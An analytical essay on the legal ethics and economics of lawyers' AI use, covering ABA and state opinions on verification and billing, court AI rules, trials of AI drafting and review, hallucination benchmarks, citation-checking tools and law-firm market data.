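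A lawyer who signs a court filing has less freedom to delegate its review. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a lawyer who signs under Rule 11 can't rely on a trusted subordinate to decide whether the paper is legally sound. The Court also held that the rule, as it then stood, did not allow sanctions against the signer's firm, but a 1993 amendment made firms jointly responsible except in exceptional circumstances.

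Opinion 512 calls for managers to set clear policies on which uses of AI the firm permits, and for supervisors to make sure lawyers and staff follow them. Internet for Lawyers, a legal research and training site, lists the Florida Bar's Advisory Opinion 24-1, approved six months earlier in January 2024, among the state opinions that require lawyers to verify AI work. The Florida opinion compares the software to a nonlawyer assistant, so a lawyer has to review its draft much as they would review a paralegal's. The comparison makes clear that checking is the lawyer's job, but it may mislead lawyers about how to check, since AI can invent a case with a plausible volume and page number and a paralegal seldom does.

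### How much verification is enough

Opinion 512 sets no fixed amount of checking. It says the right amount depends on the tool and the task, and that relying on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent verification could breach the duty of competence. Its main example is a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts. The lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read them all if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts, comparing them with the summaries and finding the summaries accurate. The opinion also says that a tool designed for legal work, or a limited task such as generating ideas, may need less checking, particularly when the lawyer's past experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for trusting it.

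The test in the opinion's contract example can miss errors. If a tool gets one contract in fifty wrong, a lawyer who tests it on twenty contracts will find no errors about two times in three. A lawyer who then relies on it for a thousand contracts will get about twenty wrong results. Under the opinion, the lawyer must judge whether that is acceptable, which depends on how much harm the mistakes would do. The vendor may also update the model between the test and the job.

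The committee was stricter about court filings and offered no sampling option for them. Before submitting anything to a court, lawyers have to review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including misstatements of law, missing authority that controls the case, and misleading arguments. Confirming that each case exists would not be enough.

### What an hourly bill may include

The ABA's basic rule on billing hours dates from 1993, when its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 93-379. The opinion covers lawyers who agree to bill by the hour and then finish unusually fast. Spahn, a lawyer at McGuireWoods, quotes its conclusion that the savings "must inure to the benefit of the client" and must not become a chance to bill "phantom hours". Lawyers also can't charge two clients for the same time, such as when they fly somewhere for one client and work for another on the plane.

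Opinion 512 gives the example of a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering facts into a program that then drafts a pleading. The lawyer may charge for the 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft for accuracy and completeness, though a client can still refuse to pay for the review.

The 1993 opinion also covers firms that fill the saved time with extra work. In the committee's view, a lawyer who drags out or overstaffs a project to produce hours has not earned the fee. Bar authorities discipline lawyers for doing unnecessary work, but they must first show that it was unnecessary, and they find it as hard as a client does to judge whether a sixth hour of research was worthwhile. The rules are even less clear about a lawyer who never opens the AI tool and honestly spends 20 hours on a brief that others finish in 8. Rule 1.5 prohibits unreasonable fees, and a client could argue that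 20 hours became unreasonable once most competent lawyers needed fewer, but neither ABA opinion adopts that position.

Under Opinion 512, lawyers generally can't bill clients for learning to use AI, because staying competent with the tools they regularly use is their own responsibility. If a client asks for a specific tool that the lawyer doesn't know, the lawyer may charge for learning it, preferably under a written agreement. Rule 5.1 leads firms to train their lawyers, and since most of that training can't be billed, the firm or its associates bear the cost.

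The committee distinguished between software that counts as overhead and software that counts as an expense. AI built into a word processor is overhead, like rent, and the firm recovers the cost through its rates unless it has told the client otherwise in advance. If an outside vendor charges the firm for each use of a tool, such as reviewing thousands of contracts for one client, the firm can ordinarily pass on what it paid, but it can't add a markup without telling the client. The 1993 committee explained that a lawyer sells legal services, "not photocopy paper, tuna fish sandwiches, computer time or messenger services". It allowed firms to charge for services they provide themselves, such as copying, at direct cost plus a reasonable share of the related overhead. The law firm Stinson objects that the ABA read these limits into Rule 1.5, whose text doesn't contain them.

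This treatment gives firms a mild reason to prefer tools priced by use, which they can charge to a client, over subscriptions, which they usually can't. It also means that a firm can't quietly profit from the software itself, so any profit from AI has to come through the fee.

A firm that bills by the hour can still ask to keep part of the savings. The 1993 committee allowed a lawyer, "with full disclosure", to suggest extra payment for an especially efficient result. The D.C. Bar's *Disclosure of Billing Practices* (1996) describes a firm that told clients it would bill on a "time basis", then added an administrative fee of 10–20% and sometimes a "value" premium of 20–200%, all under a single line for services. The D.C. committee found this dishonest and misleading. It generally accepted a second arrangement, in which the firm explained that the fee would reflect effort, expertise, urgency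 and a supervision charge, and gave a likely range such as $800–2,000. The committee required only that clients know how the firm calculates its charges, and did not decide whether any of them was too high.

The North Carolina State Bar reached a similar position on reused work in its opinion RPC 190. When a lawyer adapts an old memo for a new client, the product is worth more than the time it took, as it is when a lawyer drafts with AI. Under the opinion, the lawyer may charge for that value if the client has expressly agreed to a reasonable fee that isn't based on hours.

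### Fixed fees in the ABA and Virginia opinions

Opinion 512's position on flat fees is more contentious. It says that if AI lets a lawyer finish much faster, charging the same flat fee as for work done without AI may be unreasonable. In support, it quotes a court's statement that a fee is unreasonable if the lawyer did little or no work for it.

Virginia took a different view in the Supreme Court of Virginia's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025). The state bar filed its proposal in July 2025, and the court approved the final text on November 24, 2025, effective immediately. The opinion does not change the rule on hourly billing. For other fees, it is "not per se unreasonable" to charge the same amount with AI as without it.

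The Virginia opinion goes through the factors that Rule 1.5 lists for judging a fee. The clause that lists "time and labor" also lists the difficulty of the questions and the skill the work requires. Other factors include the result obtained and the lawyer's experience and reputation. AI cuts the time, but the opinion notes that it can raise the skill required, because somebody has to know when to use the tool, how to instruct it and how to spot its errors. The opinion concludes that time should not be the "preeminent or determinative factor". It accepts that market prices may fall as lawyers become more efficient, but it doesn't read Rule 1.5 as requiring lawyers to give up the gain before the market forces them to.

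The Daily Record (2025), a Maryland legal newspaper, described Virginia's position as different from the ABA's, though strictly speaking the two are compatible. The ABA committee wrote that an unchanged fee *may* be unreasonable, and Virginia's opinion holds that it isn't *automatically* unreasonable. But under the ABA's approach, a large drop in hours is itself a reason to question the price, while under Virginia's it is one fact among many. Neither opinion gives a number, so neither settles whether a lawyer can still charge $10,000 for the brief that now takes 8 hours. A lawyer in Virginia has more arguments for defending that fee.

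The opinions also affect whether clients learn that a firm used AI. Virginia's Rule 1.5(b) requires a lawyer to explain the fee adequately, and under the state's opinion a client may need more explanation when a tool has sharply reduced the lawyer's hours. Opinion 512 requires lawyers to tell clients about AI if they ask, or if an engagement agreement or the client's outside counsel guidelines (its written terms for law firms) require it. Lawyers must also consult the client when using AI is relevant to the basis or reasonableness of the fee. Charging the same flat fee for much faster work would seem to meet that test, so a firm that follows the ABA opinion can't easily keep its old price without telling the client about the AI.

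North Carolina's 2024 opinion on AI allows a flat fee for documents drafted with AI if the client consents and the fee isn't "clearly excessive". That phrase comes from the ABA's 1969 code. The ABA replaced it in 1983 with the current ban on "unreasonable" fees, but North Carolina kept the older, looser wording. The same flat fee could be safer in North Carolina than in a state that uses the ABA's wording and follows the ABA's opinion.

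### The objection that the ABA penalizes efficiency

Critics of Opinion 512 argue that it leaves efficient lawyers worse off however they charge. Lawyers who bill by the hour lose pay for every hour AI saves, and those who switch to fixed fees may have to cut the fee as well, even though they have bought the software and learned it on their own time. On this view, the ABA tells lawyers to keep up with technology and then takes away the reward for doing so. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* praises the committee for accepting AI as legitimate and for its guidance on confidentiality, but complains that the opinion "misfires on the issue of attorney fees". The complaint is older than generative AI. *The Alternative Billing Diner* (Ullrick, 2000) discussed the conflict between Opinion 93-379 and faster technology and called for a new way of billing.

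Defenders of limiting hourly fees to time actually worked have a good argument. The client agreed to buy time, and a firm that charges for 20 hours after working 8 has lied about what it sold. The firm can raise its rate, propose a fixed fee for the next matter, or openly ask for a bonus. Asking for a bonus will probably bring in little, since a client has little reason to pay more once the work is done.

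The ABA opinion is weaker on fixed fees. Defenders can point out that it says only that charging the same fixed fee when AI saves time "may" be unreasonable, and that time is still only one factor under Rule 1.5. Some clients also need protection. Someone who pays $2,000 for a will has little idea that it took twenty minutes and can't easily compare prices. But a company's legal department that negotiates a price for a type of work, knowing that firms use AI, doesn't need a bar committee to recalculate the price afterward. The opinion doesn't distinguish between these clients, and lawyers have to guess how many saved hours make an agreed price improper. Lawyers who charge fixed fees already had a reason to hide how quickly they finished the work, and the ABA's wording gives them more reason to do so.

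Virginia's approach fits the text of Rule 1.5 better. It also weakens that motive, because a lawyer who may keep the fee has less reason to avoid explaining it. But it gives less protection to the client buying the will, who would have to rely on the lawyer's explanation.

Several of those making these arguments stand to gain from them. Thomson Reuters, which has published a critique of Opinion 512 along these lines, sells AI tools that law firms would find easier to justify if they could keep the savings. The Virginia bar's members are lawyers, who also benefit when fees don't fall. This doesn't make the arguments wrong, but clients, who would pay the difference, have had less say in the debate.

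### What courts require from the person who signs

Judges began writing rules on AI in 2023, when Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in northern Texas ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a human had checked any AI-drafted text against print reporters or a traditional legal database. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025), hundreds of state and federal judges have since issued or amended orders, rules and other guidance about AI. Some of these require lawyers to disclose AI use, some require them to certify that a person verified the output, and some only remind them of existing duties.

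In the New York Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), the system's advisory committee on AI argued that inconsistent rules are hard to follow and may discourage the use of helpful tools. The committee rejected a ban on AI partly because vendors now build it into ordinary software, so lawyers may use it without realizing. It also rejected mandatory disclosure because it saw no reason for a court to know how a lawyer drafted a paper if the lawyer had reviewed it properly.

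New York's Part 161, published in the New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), took effect on June 1, 2026. It sets a statewide policy that courts should not prohibit lawyers from using AI to prepare papers or require them to disclose its use when they file. Under a model rule in an appendix, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must review it carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, the lawyer certifies that this review took place and that the paper contains nothing fabricated.

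The model rule applies only where a judge adopts it. According to the New York State Bar Association's *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026), a notice from the court system, judges may adopt it, write their own rule or add nothing. A lawyer who files invented cases before a judge with no AI rule can still be sanctioned. Under a long-standing New York rule on frivolous conduct, anyone who signs a court paper certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that it is not frivolous, and false statements of material fact count as frivolous.

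The model rule is stricter than that older duty because the signer certifies that the paper contains no fabrications, with no allowance for what they reasonably believed. It is also narrower because it is about fabricated content. A real case cited for something the court never held is not obviously "fictitious", so that error falls under the general rules. The signer also certifies that a review happened, but the wording leaves open who did it, so it may have been an associate.

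California has moved toward more disclosure and more personal checking. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) records that the governor signed the bill into law on September 30, 2026, and California statutes normally take effect on the following January 1. ComplexDiscovery, reporting in the bill's last days before the legislature, quotes its core provision that a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". The California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) reported that the bill as sent to the governor requires lawyers to disclose when they use generative AI to produce court documents. New York's policy discourages courts from demanding such disclosure.

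According to Internet for Lawyers, SB 574 also requires the lawyer responsible for a filing to personally read and verify every citation in it. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574*, which analyzed an earlier version, noted that this duty applied even when nobody had used AI. Under such a rule, neither a partner who signs nor local counsel can rely on the associate's reading. At ten minutes a case, reading the 40 cases cited in a brief would take the signer almost seven hours. Local counsel with a budget for an hour or two would have to ask the client for more money, work unpaid or decline to sign. The client may also pay for both the associate and the partner to read the same cases.

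The State Bar of California is separately rewriting its conduct rules, after the state's Supreme Court told it in August 2025 to consider doing so. LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) describes the first draft, from March, which the bar softened after public comments. The revised draft in the bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), open for comment until August 6, would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment over "all aspects" of their use of technology. Lawyers would have to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and in court papers also that none is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". This wording covers miscited real cases more clearly than New York's model rule does. The duty to verify citations would also apply to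 advice to clients and letters to the other side, which no judge reads.

In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, Los Angeles lawyer Morris (2026) supports the proposals but objects that nobody can exercise judgment over "all aspects" of software that searches several databases, sorts documents and revises its own plan before producing a draft. Morris would limit the duty to material aspects and match the amount of review to the risk, with less for formatting than for advice to a client. This is close to the ABA's position and more realistic for a firm that has to pay for the review, but the firm would have to judge the risk while under pressure to keep the bill down.

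Morris also finds the proposed comment on informing clients incomplete. Lawyers would have to consider factors such as how novel the tool is and how sophisticated the client is, but the comment doesn't specify when they must tell the client about AI use. Morris suggests requiring disclosure when AI creates a significant risk for the client or materially affects the scope, cost, manner or decision-making of the work. Under the cost criterion, a firm that bills by the hour would have to explain to the client that AI had cut the time spent on a brief from 20 hours to 8.

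The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) seeks comment on a proposed opinion about lawyers who fail to review and correct AI output. The opinion addresses whether the duties of competence and diligence require the opposing lawyer to identify misstatements in such a filing and tell the court, and when that lawyer must report the filing's author to the bar. Meeting such a duty would take time, and if the opposing lawyer bills by the hour, their client would pay for checking that the first firm skipped.

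## Experiments on time saved and errors missed

A firm's gain or loss from AI depends on how many hours the software saves and how many of those hours go to checking its work. The 20-hour brief example used invented figures for both. Researchers have measured the savings in randomized trials, which assign people by chance to work with or without AI, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the software. These trials provide much less evidence about checking.

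### Trials of drafting and research

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) had 127 law students at Minnesota and Michigan do six assignments in October 2024. Each student did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. OpenAI's o1-preview model works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI is a research product that looks up legal sources and writes from them. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), working lawyers helped develop the assignments, which included a client email, a memo and an analysis of a complaint.

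Vincent AI and o1-preview both saved time on five of the six assignments, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). Vincent AI cut the time by 14–37% and o1-preview by 12–28%. Quality rose on four assignments, by 8–15% with Vincent AI and 10–28% with o1-preview, mostly because the work was clearer and better organized. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, and neither improved the one transactional task, a non-disclosure agreement.

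The productivity gains are much larger than the time savings, at 50–130% in the 2026 article and up to 140% in an earlier version. A student who takes 37% less time does about 59% more work an hour, so the larger figures presumably also count improvements in quality. Only the time saved reduces an hourly bill. On a 20-hour brief at $500 an hour, a firm that can't resell the hours would lose $1,200 to $3,700 from a saving of 12–37%, compared with $6,000 in the invented example. The students used 2024 software, though, and current tools would probably save more.

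Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations and work done with Vincent AI contained 3. According to the abstract of the earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students using Vincent AI produced roughly as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. Each tool was used on about 254 assignments, so there was about one hallucination per 23 assignments with o1-preview and one per 85 with Vincent AI. These errors remained after whatever checking the students did. The times cover whole assignments, including any checking, but don't show how long the checking took. Unlike in a firm, no supervising partner read the work afterward.

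*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first trial of this kind, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly.

Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues published another trial in April 2026, with about 100 students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the trial's four steps. The students had 75 minutes to summarize an unfamiliar legal rule from five supplied sources, and one group used AI for this. Everyone then took a short test and wrote a 60-minute memo without AI, then had 20 minutes to revise the memo with AI.

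Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that the group that used AI produced summaries that were 50–70% better and took less time. That group also wrote better memos afterward, when nobody had AI. In the last step, weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse.

The authors advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or very short of time. The advice is sensible, but the trial didn't test it directly, because all the students revised with AI and had the same 20 minutes. Checking was also easier than in practice, because the students worked from sources they were given and didn't have to find out whether a case existed.

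### How reliable the software is now

*Hallucination-Free* (Magesh and Surani, 2025) tested an earlier generation of legal research products. It found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Newer tests give AI agents whole assignments. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026, with more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one task in which the agent receives the files for a fictional $458 million acquisition and a short instruction from a partner. The agent has to work out which contracts a change of owner would affect and write a memo for the deal team. Graders mark the memo against 57 pass-or-fail criteria covering nine issues planted in the files.

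Under all-pass scoring, the agent gets credit only if the memo meets all 57 criteria. Grupen and his co-authors argue that a report that identifies eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price of the deal or surface after it closes.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* reports that the best all-pass rate on Harvey's benchmark rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October. Part of the rise may reflect a change of tester, since the May figure comes from Harvey's initial release and the October figure from Vals AI, a company that tests models. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests research across many areas of US law, the best rate rose from 48% in July to 55% in October and was 55.77% on November 5.

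Vals AI has since moved to a corrected version of Harvey's tasks, whose scores aren't comparable with the older ones. On November 19, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first. It fully passed 27.08% of tasks and met 96.3% of criteria. Most of the gap arises because an agent must meet every criterion to pass a task. An agent that met each of 57 criteria 96.3% of the time, independently, would pass about 12% of tasks. The actual rate is higher, which suggests that failures are concentrated in the harder tasks.

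A memo that meets 96.3% of 57 criteria fails about two of them. The reviewing lawyer doesn't know which two, so has to check the whole memo. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 29 minutes and $10.55 per task, which is about the cost of one minute of an associate's time at $600 an hour. At those prices, review accounts for nearly all of the memo's cost.

A second tester, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, also compares each document with its source files and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. These are some of the results in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*:

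| Model (at its maximum setting) | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks fully passed with no material hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 meets more criteria than any other model in the table, but it also fabricates the most. A partner who judged its memo by whether it covered the right issues would be impressed, and would on average miss more than one serious fabrication. Astra for Law produces about one serious fabrication in every 33 tasks, which is much better, but a busy reviewer who rarely finds one could stop checking for them.

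These leaderboards have no score for human associates, who might not meet every criterion either. Two Vals AI studies from 2025 included lawyers. According to Oregon State Bar's *Beyond the Hype*, lawyers in the first study beat the AI tools at marking up contracts and searching company filings, and tied with the best tool at building a chronology. In the second, three legal products and ChatGPT answered 200 research questions more accurately than experienced lawyers from one firm. Ambrogi (2025), in *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, regrets that the three biggest legal research platforms didn't take part, since many firms would use those products.

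### How well people catch the errors

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the task consisted entirely of checking. A court can give a default judgment to a plaintiff when the defendant never responds. In Los Angeles debt cases, a court lawyer has about four minutes to check each file against more than a dozen requirements, and the files average 55 pages.

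The researchers had 66 law students review such files, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant gave a verdict on each requirement and quoted the passages that supported it. It extracted the quotations first, dropped any it couldn't find in the original file, and then wrote its explanation. This prevents invented quotations, but the assistant can still misread a real one.

Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. These times measure verification itself, unlike those in the drafting trials. The assistant saved the most time when a reviewer had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that students without it avoided.

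The data on the most important errors come from only 11 reviews of files with a defect serious enough to defeat the claim. Students without AI caught 8 of these defects and students with AI caught 9.

An earlier trial also suggests that software helps most when it points to the source. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave AI help to law students reading legal complaints. Highlighted passages cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time. Readers given only a summary may still check it against the document.

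The students reviewing debt files had a checklist and ten minutes per file, more than twice what court staff have. Worledge and colleagues looked at 92 cases in which a plaintiff had asked for a default judgment. The court had granted all 92, but they found six it should have rejected. This shows how much a rushed human check can let through even without AI, though it isn't an experiment, since court lawyers and students differ in more than their time limits.

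People also tend to accept a machine's output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Lawyers may likewise look up a cited case but skip the slower work of reading it. But lawyers have more at stake than the participants did, and the report notes that the bias varies with accountability.

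Some lawyers may become careful only after a bad experience. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across a fabricated citation reported checking more often. The paper treats the extra checking as a reaction to the fabrication, but students who check more will also find more fabrications. The survey also relied on students' own reports of their habits.

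None of these studies gave practicing lawyers an AI draft with planted errors and then varied how long they had to find them.

### Software that checks citations

Firms could hand part of the checking to software. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested this on 1,300 excerpts in the style of legal briefs, into which they had inserted errors. Most of the excerpts came from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had generative AI. The best system was an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 that could search legal databases and the web before deciding.

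The agent caught 84.4% of the errors but also flagged many correct citations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was 55.0%. If both figures come from the same count, only about 41% of its flags were right. That share would be lower still for a careful firm's brief, which has fewer real errors to find and more correct citations that could be flagged by mistake. A lawyer has to look into each flag. The agent also took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, so checking a long brief would take many steps.

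*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, breaks the results down by type of error, using a slightly lower overall figure of 82.8%. The agent caught every nonexistent case and 97.1% of the citations that led to a different case from the one named. It caught 84.0% of the real cases cited for something they didn't hold and 82.6% of the misquotations, but only 18.2% of the wrong page references, because free databases often leave out the official page numbers.

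Software can now find almost every nonexistent case, so a lawyer who files one has little excuse. It still misses about one in six of the real cases that are misused, which is the error that takes a lawyer longest to find by reading. Human checking misses errors too. The agent found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in the older briefs, including a volume number given as 216 instead of 276.

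Checking a case by looking it up also depends on the database containing no fake cases. According to the UNC Law Library, after a federal judge attached a fake case to a sanctions order in June 2023, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited, and removed it within days.

Citations from free chatbots still need this checking. Liu and colleagues gave the same set of about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than some earlier models had. At that rate, a brief with 40 citations would contain two or three fakes. OpenAI has released several models since, and a lawyer with a paid research tool should do better.

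### Rewarding the use of AI

A firm that worries about slow adoption may start counting how much its lawyers use AI. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical device maker in China that tracked its employees' use in this way. The company gave about 5,000 office and sales employees an internal AI assistant in March 2025, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. It then required 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of 200 yuan for repeated ones.

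Many more people tried the assistant, but they also aimed for 200 queries. Of the employees who used it, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220, with a rush at the end of each month. The company logged the text of each query, and 31% of the queries were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work.

In July the company cut the target to 100, but its branches switched at different times, and some never did. Comparing branches in the same month, the researchers estimate that the lower target reduced queries by about 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up roughly 90% of the drop, and the number of useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. The timing wasn't random, because some branches treated the memo from headquarters as a new rule and others waited for confirmation, but sales in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

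The sales result comes from a little over 500 salespeople, not lawyers. The gaming is the part most likely to carry over to law firms, since associates already work to a monthly or annual target. An associate who needs 100 more queries by Friday can ask the software to rephrase the same paragraph 100 times. If the firm doesn't count that time toward the hours target, the associate loses billable time to produce a misleading statistic, which the firm may then show to clients as proof that it has adopted AI.

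Lawyers also get no credit under a query count for closing the chatbot and reading the cases. A firm that wants verified work would do better to count the cited decisions its lawyers opened, though they could inflate that number by opening decisions without reading them. The study's more useful lesson may be that a firm should look at what people type before raising the target.

### A trial that varies pay

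No published trial of legal AI appears to have varied how lawyers are paid. The students in the default judgment trial received a $100 gift card and a free dinner, which is unlike the pay of an associate with an hours target. The predicted effects of hourly and fixed fees on checking therefore remain untested.

A trial could test how pay affects checking. Researchers would plant several errors in an AI-written brief with 40 citations, including a nonexistent case, an altered quotation and a real case that doesn't support the sentence citing it. They would give the same brief to practicing associates and ask them to get it ready to file. One group, chosen at random, would earn an hourly rate for all its time. A second would earn the same rate for editing but nothing for checking, and a third would earn a fixed sum, set so that average pay was about equal across the groups.

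Everyone would also get a $400 bonus, which they would lose if an audit found a planted error. If checking takes an hour and the lawyer values that hour at $100, then under the formula for when skipping the check is worthwhile, the fixed-fee lawyer should skip it if the chance of an audit is below 25%, because 25% of $400 is $100. The researchers could tell half of each group that 10% of briefs are audited and the other half that 50% are. If the theory is right, the fixed-fee lawyers and those with unpaid checking would check much less at 10% than at 50%, while the hourly lawyers would check at both rates. If lawyers check out of professional habit, as Kritzer and colleagues would expect, all three groups should check about the same amount.

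Software would record which cases each lawyer opened and for how long. Comparing those logs with the lawyer's reported hours would also measure padding, and an invoice with space to describe the work would show who mentioned the AI.

Such a trial would need about 170 lawyers in each pay group, or more than 500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45% in the share who catch a given error. None of the legal trials above had more than 206 participants, and they used students, who cost far less than associates. The trial would need fewer lawyers if each checked several briefs.

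A law firm could run a cheaper version on itself by counting verification time toward the hours target in some randomly chosen practice groups six months before the others. Someone outside those groups could then audit a sample of filings from both sets of groups. Unlike a one-day experiment, this would capture the effects of promotion and reputation. The audit would also give the firm a list of its own unchecked citations, which a client or a court might later ask to see.

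## Market data on hours, rates and AI adoption

Law firms already charge in different ways, so industry data can roughly substitute for the missing trial. If hourly billing slows the use of AI, firms on fixed or contingency fees should adopt it sooner than hourly firms that do similar work, and hourly firms with plenty of other work should adopt it sooner than those short of work. Hourly firms that use AI heavily should record fewer hours per matter, and then raise their rates, find more matters or move to other fees.

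Most published figures come from surveys, billing software and the accounts of large firms. They cover total hours and average rates much better than hours per matter.

### Adoption and spending at large firms

Large firms earn most of their money by the hour, and they are adopting AI quickly. Blake (2026), in *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*, reports a survey by the rankings company Best Lawyers, released in November. Among US firms with at least 20 lawyers, 28% had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with at least 150 lawyers, the share rose from 23% to 56%. Hourly billing hasn't stopped adoption, though these firms might have moved faster under another kind of fee. The firms reported their own status, and a firm could call AI "fully implemented" whether its lawyers use it every day or just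 all have a login.

The average firm spent 9.7% more on technology in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' 2026 market report, written with Georgetown's Center on Ethics and the Legal Profession. Spending on knowledge management, meaning the systems that organize a firm's past work, rose 10.5%. Both increases were about seven points above inflation, but the figures don't separate AI from other software or measure how much firms use what they buy. Thomson Reuters also cites research in which more than 80% of senior corporate lawyers did not require their outside firms to use AI.

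### Hours and rates since 2025

Demand, Thomson Reuters' term for total billable hours, grew 1.9% at the average firm in 2025, or 2.5% when the monthly figures are adjusted for working days and then averaged. Thomson Reuters attributes the growth to tariffs, changing regulation and political instability, which led companies to seek legal advice, and doesn't list AI among the causes.

Firms increased their number of lawyers by 2.9% in the same year, so hours per lawyer probably fell slightly. Thomson Reuters calls hours per lawyer "productivity", so a lawyer who uses AI to finish a 20-hour brief in 8 hours, and has no other work to do, counts as less productive. Its *2025 Q4 Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) shows productivity rising 0.4% from a year earlier, and its *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026) shows it falling 0.4%. Rates rose about 7% in both quarters.

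A good deal of AI use might not show up in total hours. If research and drafting take up 30% of a firm's hours and AI saves a quarter of that time, which is near the middle of the range in the Minnesota and Michigan trial, the firm would save 7.5% of its hours. If 28% of firms used AI that heavily, and none of them filled the saved time with other work, hours across the market would be about 2% lower than otherwise. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, by Zhang, Esposito and Yang, puts the standard deviation of annual growth in large firms' hours at 2.1 points between 2007 and 2025. A 2% saving would therefore be hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

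Forecasts of what hours would have been without AI are too inaccurate to show how AI has affected them. In January 2026, Thomson Reuters expected hours to be shrinking by the middle of the year, but they grew 2.7% in the first quarter. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) reports that the second quarter put the market on pace for its strongest year since 2021. Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in revenue to record rate increases, strong demand and higher productivity.

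In the second quarter, associates' hours rose, non-equity partners' hours rose even more, and equity partners' hours fell. If AI were removing junior research and drafting and nothing had replaced it, associates' hours should have fallen first, so the rise suggests that firms have so far found other work for any associate time that AI saves. The Institute thinks firms are deliberately building a larger, busier group of lawyers beneath fewer equity partners. That would suit those partners if they are paid on the work they bring in.

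### Why premium rates can rise while hours stand still

Revenue at the most expensive firms has grown much faster than hours. Zhang, Esposito and Yang report that the Am Law 100's revenue grew 13.0% in 2025. At the 50 of those firms in Thomson Reuters' sample, hours grew only 0.1% and rates rose about 9%. Rates and hours together account for a little over nine points of the revenue growth. The rest could come from fees that aren't hourly, offices outside the United States, or differences between the 50 firms and the full hundred.

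Flat hours and steep rates would follow from Perlin's argument if AI were saving time and firms were charging more for the remaining hours. But large firms' rates have been rising faster since 2021, before generative AI was in use, and Thomson Reuters found that firm leaders were not citing AI to justify increases. They were worried about proving that they were still worth their current rates.

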